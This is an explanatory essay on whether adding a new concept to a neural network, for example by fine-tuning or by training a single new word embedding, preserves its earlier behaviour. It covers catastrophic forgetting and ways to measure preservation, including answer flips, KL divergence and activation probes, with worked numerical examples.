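# Does adding a learned concept to a model preserve its earlier behaviour?

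## What does it mean to add a concept to a model and change nothing else?

In mathematical logic, a definition names something that the existing vocabulary could already describe. Take a theory of the whole numbers whose only special symbols are plus and equals. A logician can add the word "even" by stipulating that x is even if x = y + y for some y. The enlarged theory proves sentences that nobody could write before, such as "the sum of two even numbers is even", but it proves no new sentences in the old vocabulary. If a proof uses "even" to reach a theorem in the old vocabulary, replacing the word with its defining formula at every step gives a proof without it.

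The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) requires that any formula of the old language that can be proved with the new term could already be proved without it. Logicians call a theory extended in this way a conservative extension of the old one. Some apparent definitions fail this requirement. Suppose we define "x is G" to mean that x is greater than y and less than 10, without specifying y. Then 5 is G (take y = 3) and 5 is not G (take y = 7). In classical logic, every sentence of the old language follows from this contradiction, including the false ones.

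Engineers make a similar-looking addition when they train a working neural network to handle a new word, command or kind of image and hope that the rest of its behaviour stays the same. The base model is the model before the addition, and the updated model is the model after it. The earlier tasks are the inputs on which someone wants to keep the base model's behaviour, together with how often each input occurs. If the addition worked like a definition, the updated model would treat all those inputs exactly as the base model did. Whether it does depends on how engineers add the concept and on what counts as the same behaviour.

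### Weights, activations and probabilities

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by a table of stored numbers, adds up the products, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the resulting list on. Training sets the stored numbers, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for each input. A prompt changes only a language model's activations; the weights stay as they were, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in their draft textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

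A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding, and runs these lists through the layers. At the far end comes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token i. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the result with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. If these four words were the whole vocabulary, logits of 2.00, 1.71, 0.92 and 0.30 would give these probabilities. The exponentials are 7.39, 5.53, 2.51 and 1.35, which add up to 16.78, and 7.39 divided by 16.78 is 0.44. To write a passage, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and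 repeats the calculation on the longer text. A small shift in one distribution can therefore change the rest of the passage.

Unlike the logician's addition of "even", adding a word to the model's vocabulary changes the probabilities of the existing words, because all the probabilities share one denominator. A fifth word with a logit of 0 increases the denominator by 1, which lowers the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.42 even though its own logit hasn't changed.

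### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, developers may take a model trained to predict words and train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. For each example, the training algorithm, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Earlier tasks affect this calculation only if the dataset includes examples of them.

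Even a network with two weights can lose earlier behaviour when it learns something new. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ initially. The earlier task consists of a single input, (1, 0), for which the output is 1. Fine-tuning then trains the network to output 3 for a new input, (1, 1). The two components of the new input are equal, so gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount until $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The output for the old input is now 2. The weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$ would also give 3 for the new input and would keep the old output at 1, but nothing in the fine-tuning data favoured them.

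*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an early case of new training erasing old learning, which McCloskey and Cohen reported in 1989. They trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 that add two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth. They called this catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, and traced it to the single set of shared weights that also lets such networks generalise.

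Because different pieces of learning share weights, it is hard to say where in a network any one of them sits. Researchers who study the insides of networks therefore usually look for learning in the activations, and describe it in terms of features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a concept or pattern in the input, such as "yellow", that a layer encodes as a direction in its activation space. On this account, the layer's activations are the sum of all its feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. Suppose a layer has only two activations, with (1, 0) as the direction for "yellow" and (0, 1) as the direction for "round". A lemon that is 0.9 yellow and 0.6 round produces the activations (0.9, 0.6). Later layers recover the yellowness with a readout, which here is the first number. Real layers often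 encode more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the directions overlap and the readouts are noisier. Masip and colleagues acknowledge that treating features as directions is a working assumption.

### Four ways to put the concept in

The most cautious method adds a new input word and leaves every existing weight unchanged. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give a language model a new word and train only that word's embedding. Each training prompt contains the new word and is paired with one response to favour and one to reject. In one experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Google's Gemma model never met the length limits on the test instructions when asked in ordinary English, but met them far more often when the request used the new word. If a prompt doesn't contain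 the new word, the model behaves as it did before, because none of the numbers in the calculation has changed. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes the method for several new words.

The idea is older than large language models. *One-shot and few-shot learning of word embeddings* (2017) used this approach to teach a network a new word from as little as one sentence, on the grounds that training the whole network on that sentence would cause catastrophic interference. It credits the approach to Rumelhart and Todd, who in 1993 taught a simple network about a new input by training only the connections from that input to the first hidden layer.

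A second possibility is to add new units. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) models what happens when a learner learns one new fact, for instance that a familiar animal has an unfamiliar property. The network gets an extra output unit for the property, and training adjusts only the connections to it from the existing hidden layer. For an unfamiliar animal, the network gets an extra input unit instead, and training adjusts only the connections from that unit. A new word's embedding is an example of this second case, since it is the set of connections from one extra input unit. The old outputs don't change as long as each output unit is computed independently. If the output units share a softmax, a new one takes some probability from the others, as the fifth word did above.

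Restricted changes to existing weights go further, because the old behaviour may depend on those weights. In the two-weight network, holding $w_1$ fixed and training only $w_2$ finds the harmless solution, but it is harmless only because the second entry of the one earlier input is zero. The output for an earlier input of (1, 1) would have changed.

*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests a restricted change on a larger scale. A language model writes a program, and the program computes new weights for another network without gradient descent. One of the networks translates simple commands into sequences of actions. Its training data contained the command "jump" only on its own, and it failed on every command that combined "jump" with other words. The program set the embedding of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added a row of output weights for the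 jumping action. With these 257 weights changed, the network got 99.8% of the combinations exactly right, and Li and colleagues report no change on the old commands. A comparison network, trained on commands generated from the full grammar, reached 99.6% with 152,718 changed weights. Even a small change can affect the old commands, though. A different program, for the phrase "around right", changed 25,056 weights and lowered the score on the old commands by 0.3 points.

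Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is also a restricted change. It freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix that is added to them. The network uses the summed weights, so its outputs on old inputs can change.

Unrestricted fine-tuning can change every weight, so it has the most room to learn, but the earlier tasks have no protection beyond what the training data happen to provide. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that protecting earlier tasks can limit learning when examples are few. They gave a network that moves to named objects in a simulated world eight demonstrations of picking one up. Gradient training on those demonstrations reached at most 1.1% pickup success when the earlier task had to be preserved, compared with 98.4% for a program written by a language model. The comparison is not quite even, because the language model brought a great deal of prior knowledge.

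### Three things that might survive

"The model still behaves as before" could mean any of three things. In the strictest sense, the updated model gives the same output distribution as the base model on every earlier input, which is the nearest counterpart of a conservative extension. In a weaker sense, its average score on the earlier tasks stays the same. In a third sense, its internal features stay the same. A model can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them.

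A model's average accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change. Suppose the base model answers eight out of ten questions correctly, and the updated model gets the two failures right but two of the former successes wrong. Both models score 80%, but four of the ten answers differ. Li and colleagues' rule for choosing among candidate programs allows such changes. They count the old inputs that a candidate fixes, subtract the ones it breaks, and for their main image tests accept a net loss of up to 20 in 4,000. A candidate that fixed 300 images and broke 300 others would score zero and pass. The rule is sensible for an engineer who cares about overall accuracy, but it cannot show that the network handles old images as it did before.

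A model's answers can stay the same even when its distribution over next words changes. If the probability of "all" after "So long and thanks for" fell from 0.44 to 0.34 while that of "your" rose from 0.15 to 0.25, "all" would still be the most likely next word. A test that checks only the most likely word would miss the change, even though text sampled from the model would continue with "all" less often. Detecting the change requires a measure that compares whole distributions, such as KL divergence.

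A network's features can also change while its outputs stay the same on every possible input. The lemon from earlier has activations (0.9, 0.6). If the network's output is the first activation plus twice the second, the output for the lemon is 2.1. Suppose we change the earlier weights so that the first activation becomes the sum of the two old ones, and change the later weights so that they add the two activations. The lemon's activations are now (1.5, 0.6), and the output is still 2.1. The output stays the same for any object, because (a + b) + b equals a + 2b. But the direction for "round" has changed from (0, 1) to (1, 1), where it overlaps with "yellow", and anyone who still reads yellowness off the first activation gets 1.5 for an object that is 0.9 yellow.

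Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much freedom of this kind two-layer linear networks have. Replacing the weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output unchanged. They even found a solution to one task in which the hidden activations of the items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. Their exact results hold for linear networks, and simulations support them in non-linear ones. They also found that networks that must tolerate random noise in their weights have far less freedom in their representations. So features can drift while outputs stay the same, but experiments are needed to measure how far they drift in ordinary fine-tuning.

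A network's answers can also change while much of what it learned remains. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg on networks that seemed, from their answers, to have lost everything they had learned. Many of them could relearn the old material very quickly, which suggests that a good part of it was still there in some form. Later work found cases of deeper forgetting. According to Masip and colleagues, researchers often measure forgetting by performance or by the representation in the last layer, and neither would show what happened to features in earlier layers.

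Whether a model keeps its earlier behaviour also depends on which inputs count as earlier ones. In logic, a sentence belongs to the old language if it does not contain the new word. A trained model's earlier tasks have no such clear boundary, and any test covers only a sample of them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, warns that two models may agree on a set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences. Anyone who claims that a model behaves as before therefore needs either to describe the inputs they tested or to give an argument about the calculation itself, as Hewitt and colleagues can for prompts without their new word.

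## How can one tell whether earlier behaviour has survived?

Few training methods come with an argument like that, so researchers usually run the base model and the updated model on earlier inputs and compare the results. They first have to find those inputs, and nobody has a full list for a language model, because its earlier tasks in principle include everything people already use it for, in the proportions in which they use it.

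Text from pretraining, the model's first and longest stage of training, provides a partial test of whether earlier behaviour has survived. Developers often keep this text private, even when they publish the weights. Researchers who have it can measure forgetting directly. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) computes the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) on pretraining text after fine-tuning. Researchers without the data can use the base model to generate test inputs, since language models can produce text that approximates their pretraining distribution (*Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026). However, such a sample will seldom include an unusual request that occurs once in ten thousand conversations.

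Most studies rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, for example, consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Benchmarks are often loose proxies for the earlier tasks. A model could keep its MMLU score while getting worse at writing letters and summaries.

Even a representative sample can miss rare changes. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the earlier tasks and sees no change on any of them. If the true rate of change is p, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 inputs with no changes, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 changed answers a day for a service that answers a million daily requests. The bound also applies only to the kind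 of input in the sample, and a thousand rewordings of ten questions are not a thousand independent trials.

### Average scores

The coarsest measure is the change in the average score. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, gave it a standard form for networks that learn T tasks one after another. They write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task j after the network has learned task i, and define backward transfer as

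$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Backward transfer averages, over the earlier tasks, the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy just after the network learned it, so a negative value means forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen's addition network, which went from 100% to zero on the old sums, has a backward transfer of −1, the worst possible. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested networks on 20 tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a particular angle. An ordinary network that made five passes over each task finished with an average accuracy of 43% and a backward transfer of −0.40. Their method, which stores some old examples and adjusts any update that would increase the error on them, finished with 89% and −0.02.

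The average change across tasks can be zero when one task's score falls by 20 points and another's rises by 20. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports the worst change in any capability within each training run.

More fundamentally, a model that corrects half of its predecessor's mistakes has positive backward transfer but no longer behaves as its predecessor did. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato considered holding the network's old predictions fixed but decided against it, because the network could then never get better at old tasks. That makes sense if the goal is a capable network, but testing for preservation requires a distance metric, which measures how far a model has moved from the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) separates distance metrics from capability metrics, which measure how good a model is.

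### Answers lost and answers gained

The simplest distance metric compares the two models question by question. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 70% both before and after adding the concept, but the model now gives wrong answers to 80 of the 700 questions it originally answered correctly, or 11.4%. Accuracy would stay the same with any number of losses from 0 to 300, as long as the model corrected an equal number of the 300 answers it originally got wrong.

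In real models, newly right answers can roughly offset newly wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues studied compression, which shrinks a model, for example by storing its weights with less precision. In seven benchmark tasks, accuracy moved by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Compression teaches a model nothing, yet it turned wrong answers right nearly as often as it turned right answers wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. The gap tends to be wide when the answer is right and narrow when it is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In one compressed version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones. About a third or more of the changed wrong answers become right, which roughly offsets the losses.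 Compressed models with many flips also did markedly worse than the originals on a test of two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4.

Fine-tuning can change many of a model's answers while changing its accuracy only slightly. In an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), the accuracy of a small Llama 2 chat model fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the base model on just 67.2% of the questions. In some of the disagreements, one wrong answer replaced another, which does not affect accuracy.

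In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted lost and gained answers for almost 30 combinations of model and training. They used 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into nearly 100 subdomains. Each model had to reason step by step and finish with the letter of its chosen option. The results below are percentages of all questions, corrected for lucky guesses.

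| Base model and further training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to follow instructions | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to follow instructions | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to follow instructions | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained further on code | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on mathematics (OpenMath2) | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Llama's losses and gains from instruction training nearly balance overall, but individual categories show large net changes in opposite directions. In the category that Harmon and colleagues call culture, which covers questions about sports and film recommendations, the model lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%, while in mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. They conclude that common training pipelines cause less forgetting than older work on sequential learning suggests, but that average scores hide a good part of the forgetting that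 does occur.

Studies may calculate these percentages differently. Harmon and colleagues divide the losses by all questions, so the 80 losses in the 1,000-question example would count as 8% before any correction. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the questions the old model got right, which gives 11.4%. Dutta and colleagues count flips in both directions, which gives 16%.

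### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some lost answers were never knowledge in the first place. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. A guesser is then right once for every k − 1 misses, so if the accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). At 70% accuracy with four options this comes to 10%, which leaves 60% that the model really knows. They estimate the losses due to luck by multiplying the lucky share before training by the error rate afterwards:

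$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\bigr)$$

In the 1,000-question example this is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, so the corrected loss is 8% − 3% = 5%. (Harmon and colleagues' own illustration, a fall from 80% to 70%, gives a corrected loss of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

The correction is probably too small. It uses the error rate over all questions, but the lucky guesses all fell on questions the model didn't know, and it probably still doesn't know most of them. Suppose the updated model knows the same 600 answers and guesses afresh on the other 400. About three-quarters of the 100 lucky answers will become wrong, and about a quarter of the 300 wrong ones will become right. The model would then show about 75 losses and 75 gains even though its knowledge had not changed, nearly as many as the 80 and 80 in the table. The formula would remove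 only 30 of the 75 losses.

That is the extreme case. Models don't guess evenly, and a model that always makes the same guess on the same question would produce no such flips. The rate at which answers change by chance therefore has to be measured for each model.

### Running the base model against itself

The obvious control is to run the base model twice and count how many answers differ. The temperature setting determines how strongly the random draw of each token favours likely ones. Even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most likely token, the output often differs between runs, because small differences in how the software carries out the arithmetic can change which token comes out as most likely when two are nearly tied.

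How often outcomes change when the same model is rerun depends heavily on the task. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models on 6,596 wordings of school mathematics problems, always taking the most likely token, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally in both directions. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web programming tasks (11.5%) flipped between passing and failing when the same model ran twice at temperature zero. Programs are longer than answers to school problems, so there are more places where a small difference can change the rest of the text.

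These figures affect how to read the 1,000-question table. If the base model flips 20 answers between two of its own runs, then 160 flips after training are strong evidence of a real change. If it flips 115, most of the 160 would probably have happened without training. The control also corrects for a bias in counting losses, because the base model gets some questions right by luck on the first run and so will do a little worse on the questions it got right when it is run again.

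Some studies use a statistical test instead. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) applies a sign test to the pairs of answers in which exactly one model was right, because an edit with no effect would shift answers equally often in each direction. The test is suitable for checking whether an edit helped, but it cannot detect the kind of change in the table. It would find no effect in 80 losses and 80 gains, even if comparing two runs of the base model would have produced only ten of each.

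Asking each question several times helps separate real changes from noise. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked successive versions of two models 2,000 hard multiple-choice questions, ten times each. For every question, he divided the change in the share of right answers by an estimate of its typical noise, and counted the change as reliable if the ratio exceeded 1.96. Clinical psychologists use the same index to judge whether a patient has really improved. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, overall accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, but while accuracy reliably improved on 306 questions, it reliably fell on 254. In half of these cases, the number of right answers out of ten changed by at least nine, which noise cannot plausibly explain.

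Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and found that the 254 losses fell within the range that shuffling produces, whose upper limit was 299. But randomly counting each of the 560 changed questions as a gain or a loss, with equal probability, gives almost exactly the same limit. The shuffle therefore appears to test whether gains outnumber losses, much like the sign test, and gives little reason to doubt the changes themselves. A more serious limitation here is that the two Qwen models have different sizes, so the later one cannot be the earlier one with a learned concept added.

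For the other pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, Cacioli compared the repeated measurements with a single run at temperature zero. The single run flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over ten answers. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, mostly because the share of right answers had shifted without changing the top choice.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in such tests. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. Data noise comes from the particular choice of test questions. Repeating the questions doesn't reduce it, but comparing the models question by question does, since both face the same easy and hard items. On a set of 164 programming problems, with accuracy around 50%, a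 tester who treats the two models' scores as separate samples can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing the answers by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. For the 1,000-question table, pairing gives a margin of about 2.5 points either way, so accuracy on the wider population of questions may have risen or fallen modestly even if the measured accuracy is unchanged.

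The wording and layout of the prompt can also make a model appear to have lost earlier behaviour. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes answered an ordinary question with a program that contained the answer, where the marking software could miss it. Forgetting looked severe when they gave such models a plain chat prompt, but much of it disappeared when they put a few worked examples first. Another model, asked for the letter of an option, gave the number printed beside it.

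A tester can rerun the base model with reworded prompts to measure how many answers change with wording alone. This control isn't enough if training has changed how the model presents its answers, because the base model doesn't share that change. The tester then also has to try the updated model in several formats. If the earlier answer returns in one of them, the knowledge survived, although a user whose software expects a single-letter answer has still lost behaviour they relied on.

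### Comparing probabilities

Right and wrong are a coarse summary of a language model's output probabilities. The usual measure of how far these have moved is the KL divergence. For a base distribution P and an updated distribution Q it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose the base model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the updated model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first option is still the most probable, but the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(1) = 0.2355 − 0.1386 + 0, or about 0.097 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Divergences add up over a text. If the divergence is 0.097 nats at each of 100 tokens, a passage written by the base model would typically be about 16,000 times as probable under the base model as under the updated one.

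Testers compare two models on whole passages by having both assign a probability to each token of the same fixed text. If each model wrote its own text, the two would soon be predicting the next word of different passages. Using a fixed text also avoids most of the noise described in the previous section, because nothing is drawn at random. But it requires access to the models' probabilities, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

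The choice of text and the direction of the formula matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose the base model produces an insult with probability one in a million and the updated model with probability one in a hundred. With the base model as P, the divergence is only 0.010 nats, because the formula weights each outcome by how often the base model produces it. With the updated model as P, it is 0.082. A tester who scores only text written by the base model could therefore miss something the updated model has started to do. Sheng and Lu compute the divergence in both directions and score texts from both models. Averaging over inputs can also hide a problem. If the updated model diverges by 0.097 nats on one input in a hundred and not at all on the rest, the mean is about 0.001.

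When a model gains a new vocabulary word, a tester must also decide whether to include that word in the comparison. Adding a fifth word to the four that could follow "So long and thanks for" lowered the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.42. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.058 nats, but in the opposite direction it is infinite, because the base model gave the new word no probability. If the tester removes the fifth word and rescales the probabilities of the other four to add up to 1, the divergence is exactly zero. Sheng and Lu did something similar when they compared two versions of the model Mistral, masking the 768 tokens found only in the later one. Masking is the closest practical equivalent to the logician's restriction to the old vocabulary. It fairly tests how the model ranks the old words, but it doesn't measure how often the new word appears where it isn't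 wanted.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* uses a related measure, the updated model's cross-entropy on the base model's predictions. If the target is the base model's first choice, the cross-entropy in the three-option example is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. An unchanged model would score −ln 0.7, or 0.36, whereas its KL divergence would be zero, so this measure needs a baseline too.

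When a model's probabilities diverge more from the original model's, more of its answers usually change. Across Dutta and colleagues' compressed models, the rank correlation between KL divergence and flips on MMLU was 0.98. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that the share of flipped decisions is about equal to the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. This rule describes averages and is of little use for predicting whether a single answer will flip. In the three-option example, the distance is 0.2 and the answer did not flip.

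Nor does a large divergence mean that an answer got worse. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which right answers would turn wrong when developers replaced one model version with the next. The new model's confidence in its own answer was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures of divergence added information more often on harder mathematics and on programming, although one of the programming tests had only 10 to 17 lost answers for each pair of models. (Whether KL divergence also predicts the overall amount of forgetting is a matter of dispute.)

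### Comparing activations

Even if the old and new models give the same probabilities on the test inputs, they may compute them differently. A simple measure of internal change is the cosine distance between their activations on the same text, $1 - \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})$. It is 0 if the two activation vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The lemon whose activations went from (0.9, 0.6) to (1.5, 0.6) has a cosine distance of about 0.02, even though the network's output was identical. If we rotated all of a layer's activations by 90 degrees in a plane and changed the next layer to undo the rotation, the output would again be identical, but the distance for an activation in that plane would be 1. The distance can also be small when the output changes a great deal, because a later layer may multiply a small movement by a large weight. Cosine distance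 also requires both models to have layers of the same width, which was true of only three of the pairs that Sheng and Lu studied.

One way to avoid the rotation problem is to compute, for each model, how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, and then compare the two tables of similarities. Rotating a layer does not change its table. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used index, works this way. But the score can be high even when the model has lost a small feature among many, such as the one distinction someone cares about.

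Linear probes test for a particular distinction. A researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, such as yellow and non-yellow fruit, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the label. After an update, the researcher can reuse the old probe or fit a new one, and the results can disagree. Reusing the old probe tests whether the old readout still works, which matters to anyone who has built a monitor on the model's activations. For the lemon it doesn't work, since it now gives 1.5 instead of 0.9. Fitting a new probe tests whether the information is still available in some linear form, which matters to someone asking whether the model has lost the concept. For the lemon it is still available, since subtracting the second activation from the first gives 0.9 again.

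A successful new probe shows that the information is present, but the model may no longer use it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models trained on artificial grammars, fine-tuning suppressed old behaviour quickly but changed the internal representations much more slowly. Soon after an update, a model's outputs may therefore suggest that it has lost something its activations still contain. For a more detailed comparison, researchers can track individual features, for instance by measuring how much of a dimension is dedicated to each one (its allocated capacity), or by training a crosscoder on the original and updated models to find the features they share.

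## What happens when a new word is added and every other weight is frozen?

If the only new thing in a model is the embedding of one extra word, we can show from the model's calculation that its earlier behaviour is preserved on every prompt that doesn't contain the word. Comparing samples can at best show that the behaviour has probably survived. Hewitt and colleagues proposed this method, called neologism learning, in February 2025, and *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* tested it on more concepts that October.

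The researchers first add the new word to the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, and add a list of numbers for it to the table of embeddings. This list starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate". They then put the new word into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer", where the tilde marks the invented word. They pair each request with a preferred response and a rejected one, and the rejected one is usually the model's default answer. Training passes the error signal back through every layer to the new embedding, but changes only that embedding.

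If a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model never uses the new embedding, so its output stays exactly the same. This holds even for untested prompts. Soft prompting, an older method that also trains only embeddings, puts them in front of every input, so it can change the model's behaviour on any prompt.

The guarantee holds only when the new word is absent from all the text the model reads. A chatbot normally processes the conversation so far before each reply, so if a user types the new word once and then asks about something else, the word is still in the input and the guarantee no longer covers the reply.

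### Why the model can't produce the new word

A model usually uses the words in its vocabulary at the output as well as the input. It takes the dot product of its final activations, h, with each word's output embedding, e, and the result, h·e, is that word's logit. In the October method, the new word is not added at the output, so the model still chooses only among the old words.

Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, a note that Hewitt wrote in 2021, shows what can happen otherwise. Let Z be the sum of exp(h·e) over all the old words, which is the denominator of the old softmax. A new word adds its own term to the denominator, so the probability of an old word w becomes

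$$p'(w) = \frac{\exp(h\cdot e_w)}{Z+\exp(h\cdot e_{\text{new}})} = \frac{p(w)}{1+\exp(h\cdot e_{\text{new}})/Z}$$

Every old word's probability shrinks by the same factor. The ratio p(w)/p′(w) is therefore the same for all of them, and the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of that ratio, is simply

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)} = \ln\left(1+\frac{\exp(h\cdot e_{\text{new}})}{Z}\right)$$

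How much harm the new word does depends on how large exp(h·e_new) is relative to Z. Suppose a model has three words with logits of −5, −6 and −7. Their exponentials are 0.00674, 0.00248 and 0.00091, so Z is about 0.0101. If the new word's embedding is all zeros, its logit is 0 whatever the activations are, and its exponential is 1, roughly a hundred times Z. If its embedding is the average of the three old ones, its logit is the average of theirs, −6.

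| | Before | New word's embedding is zero | New word's embedding is the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with logit −5 | 66.5% | 0.67% | 53.4% |
| Word with logit −6 | 24.5% | 0.25% | 19.7% |
| Word with logit −7 | 9.0% | 0.09% | 7.2% |
| New word | – | 99.0% | 19.7% |
| KL divergence (nats) | – | 4.60 | 0.22 |

With the zero embedding, the old words together keep only about 1% of the probability. A zero embedding is harmless only if the old logits are high enough. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so without the new word, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would give the three old words exactly the same probabilities as −5, −6 and −7. With the higher logits, a new word with a zero embedding would get only 8%. Training on the old vocabulary doesn't favour either level, and Hewitt's best guess is that some models end up with strongly negative logits more or less by accident.

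The average embedding avoids this problem because its logit rises and falls with the others. It also comes with a limit on the damage. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality), so for n old words exp(h·e_new) is at most Z/n, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') \le \ln\left(1+\frac1n\right)$$

For three words the limit is ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats, and the divergence in the example is 0.22 nats. The note has an equals sign in this last line, but its derivation gives an upper bound, which the divergence reaches only if all the old logits are equal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 the limit is 0.00002 nats per token.

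Hewitt ran into the problem with the smallest version of GPT-2. He added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to its vocabulary using a software library that, by default, set the new embeddings to random numbers close to zero. He then asked the model to continue "Dogs are great because they are", and it produced "Aragorn" four times, then "Frodo", then "Aragorn" again. He had not trained the model or changed any of its old weights. When he instead drew the new embeddings from close to the average of the existing ones, the model wrote an ordinary sentence about dogs. GPT-2 Large never had the problem, and its KL divergences were around zero even with zero embeddings, so a test on that model alone would have missed it.

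A tiny probability per token can still matter in a long text. If the new word's probability is at the limit for a vocabulary of 50,000, the word has about a 2% chance of appearing somewhere in 1,000 tokens. Once it appears, it becomes part of the input for the rest of the passage, and the formulas no longer apply.

By the formula for p′, adding a word shrinks the probabilities of all the old words by the same factor. The first word in the table is therefore about 2.7 times as likely as the second in every column, even where the two share less than 1% of the probability. Removing the new word restores the old distribution exactly, whatever the new word's embedding is. This is why the old distribution came back when the fifth word was removed after "So long and thanks for".

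However, the model can read the new word but can't write it, which limits some uses. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) also train an output embedding so that the model can name the concept in its answers, then remove both embeddings before deployment.

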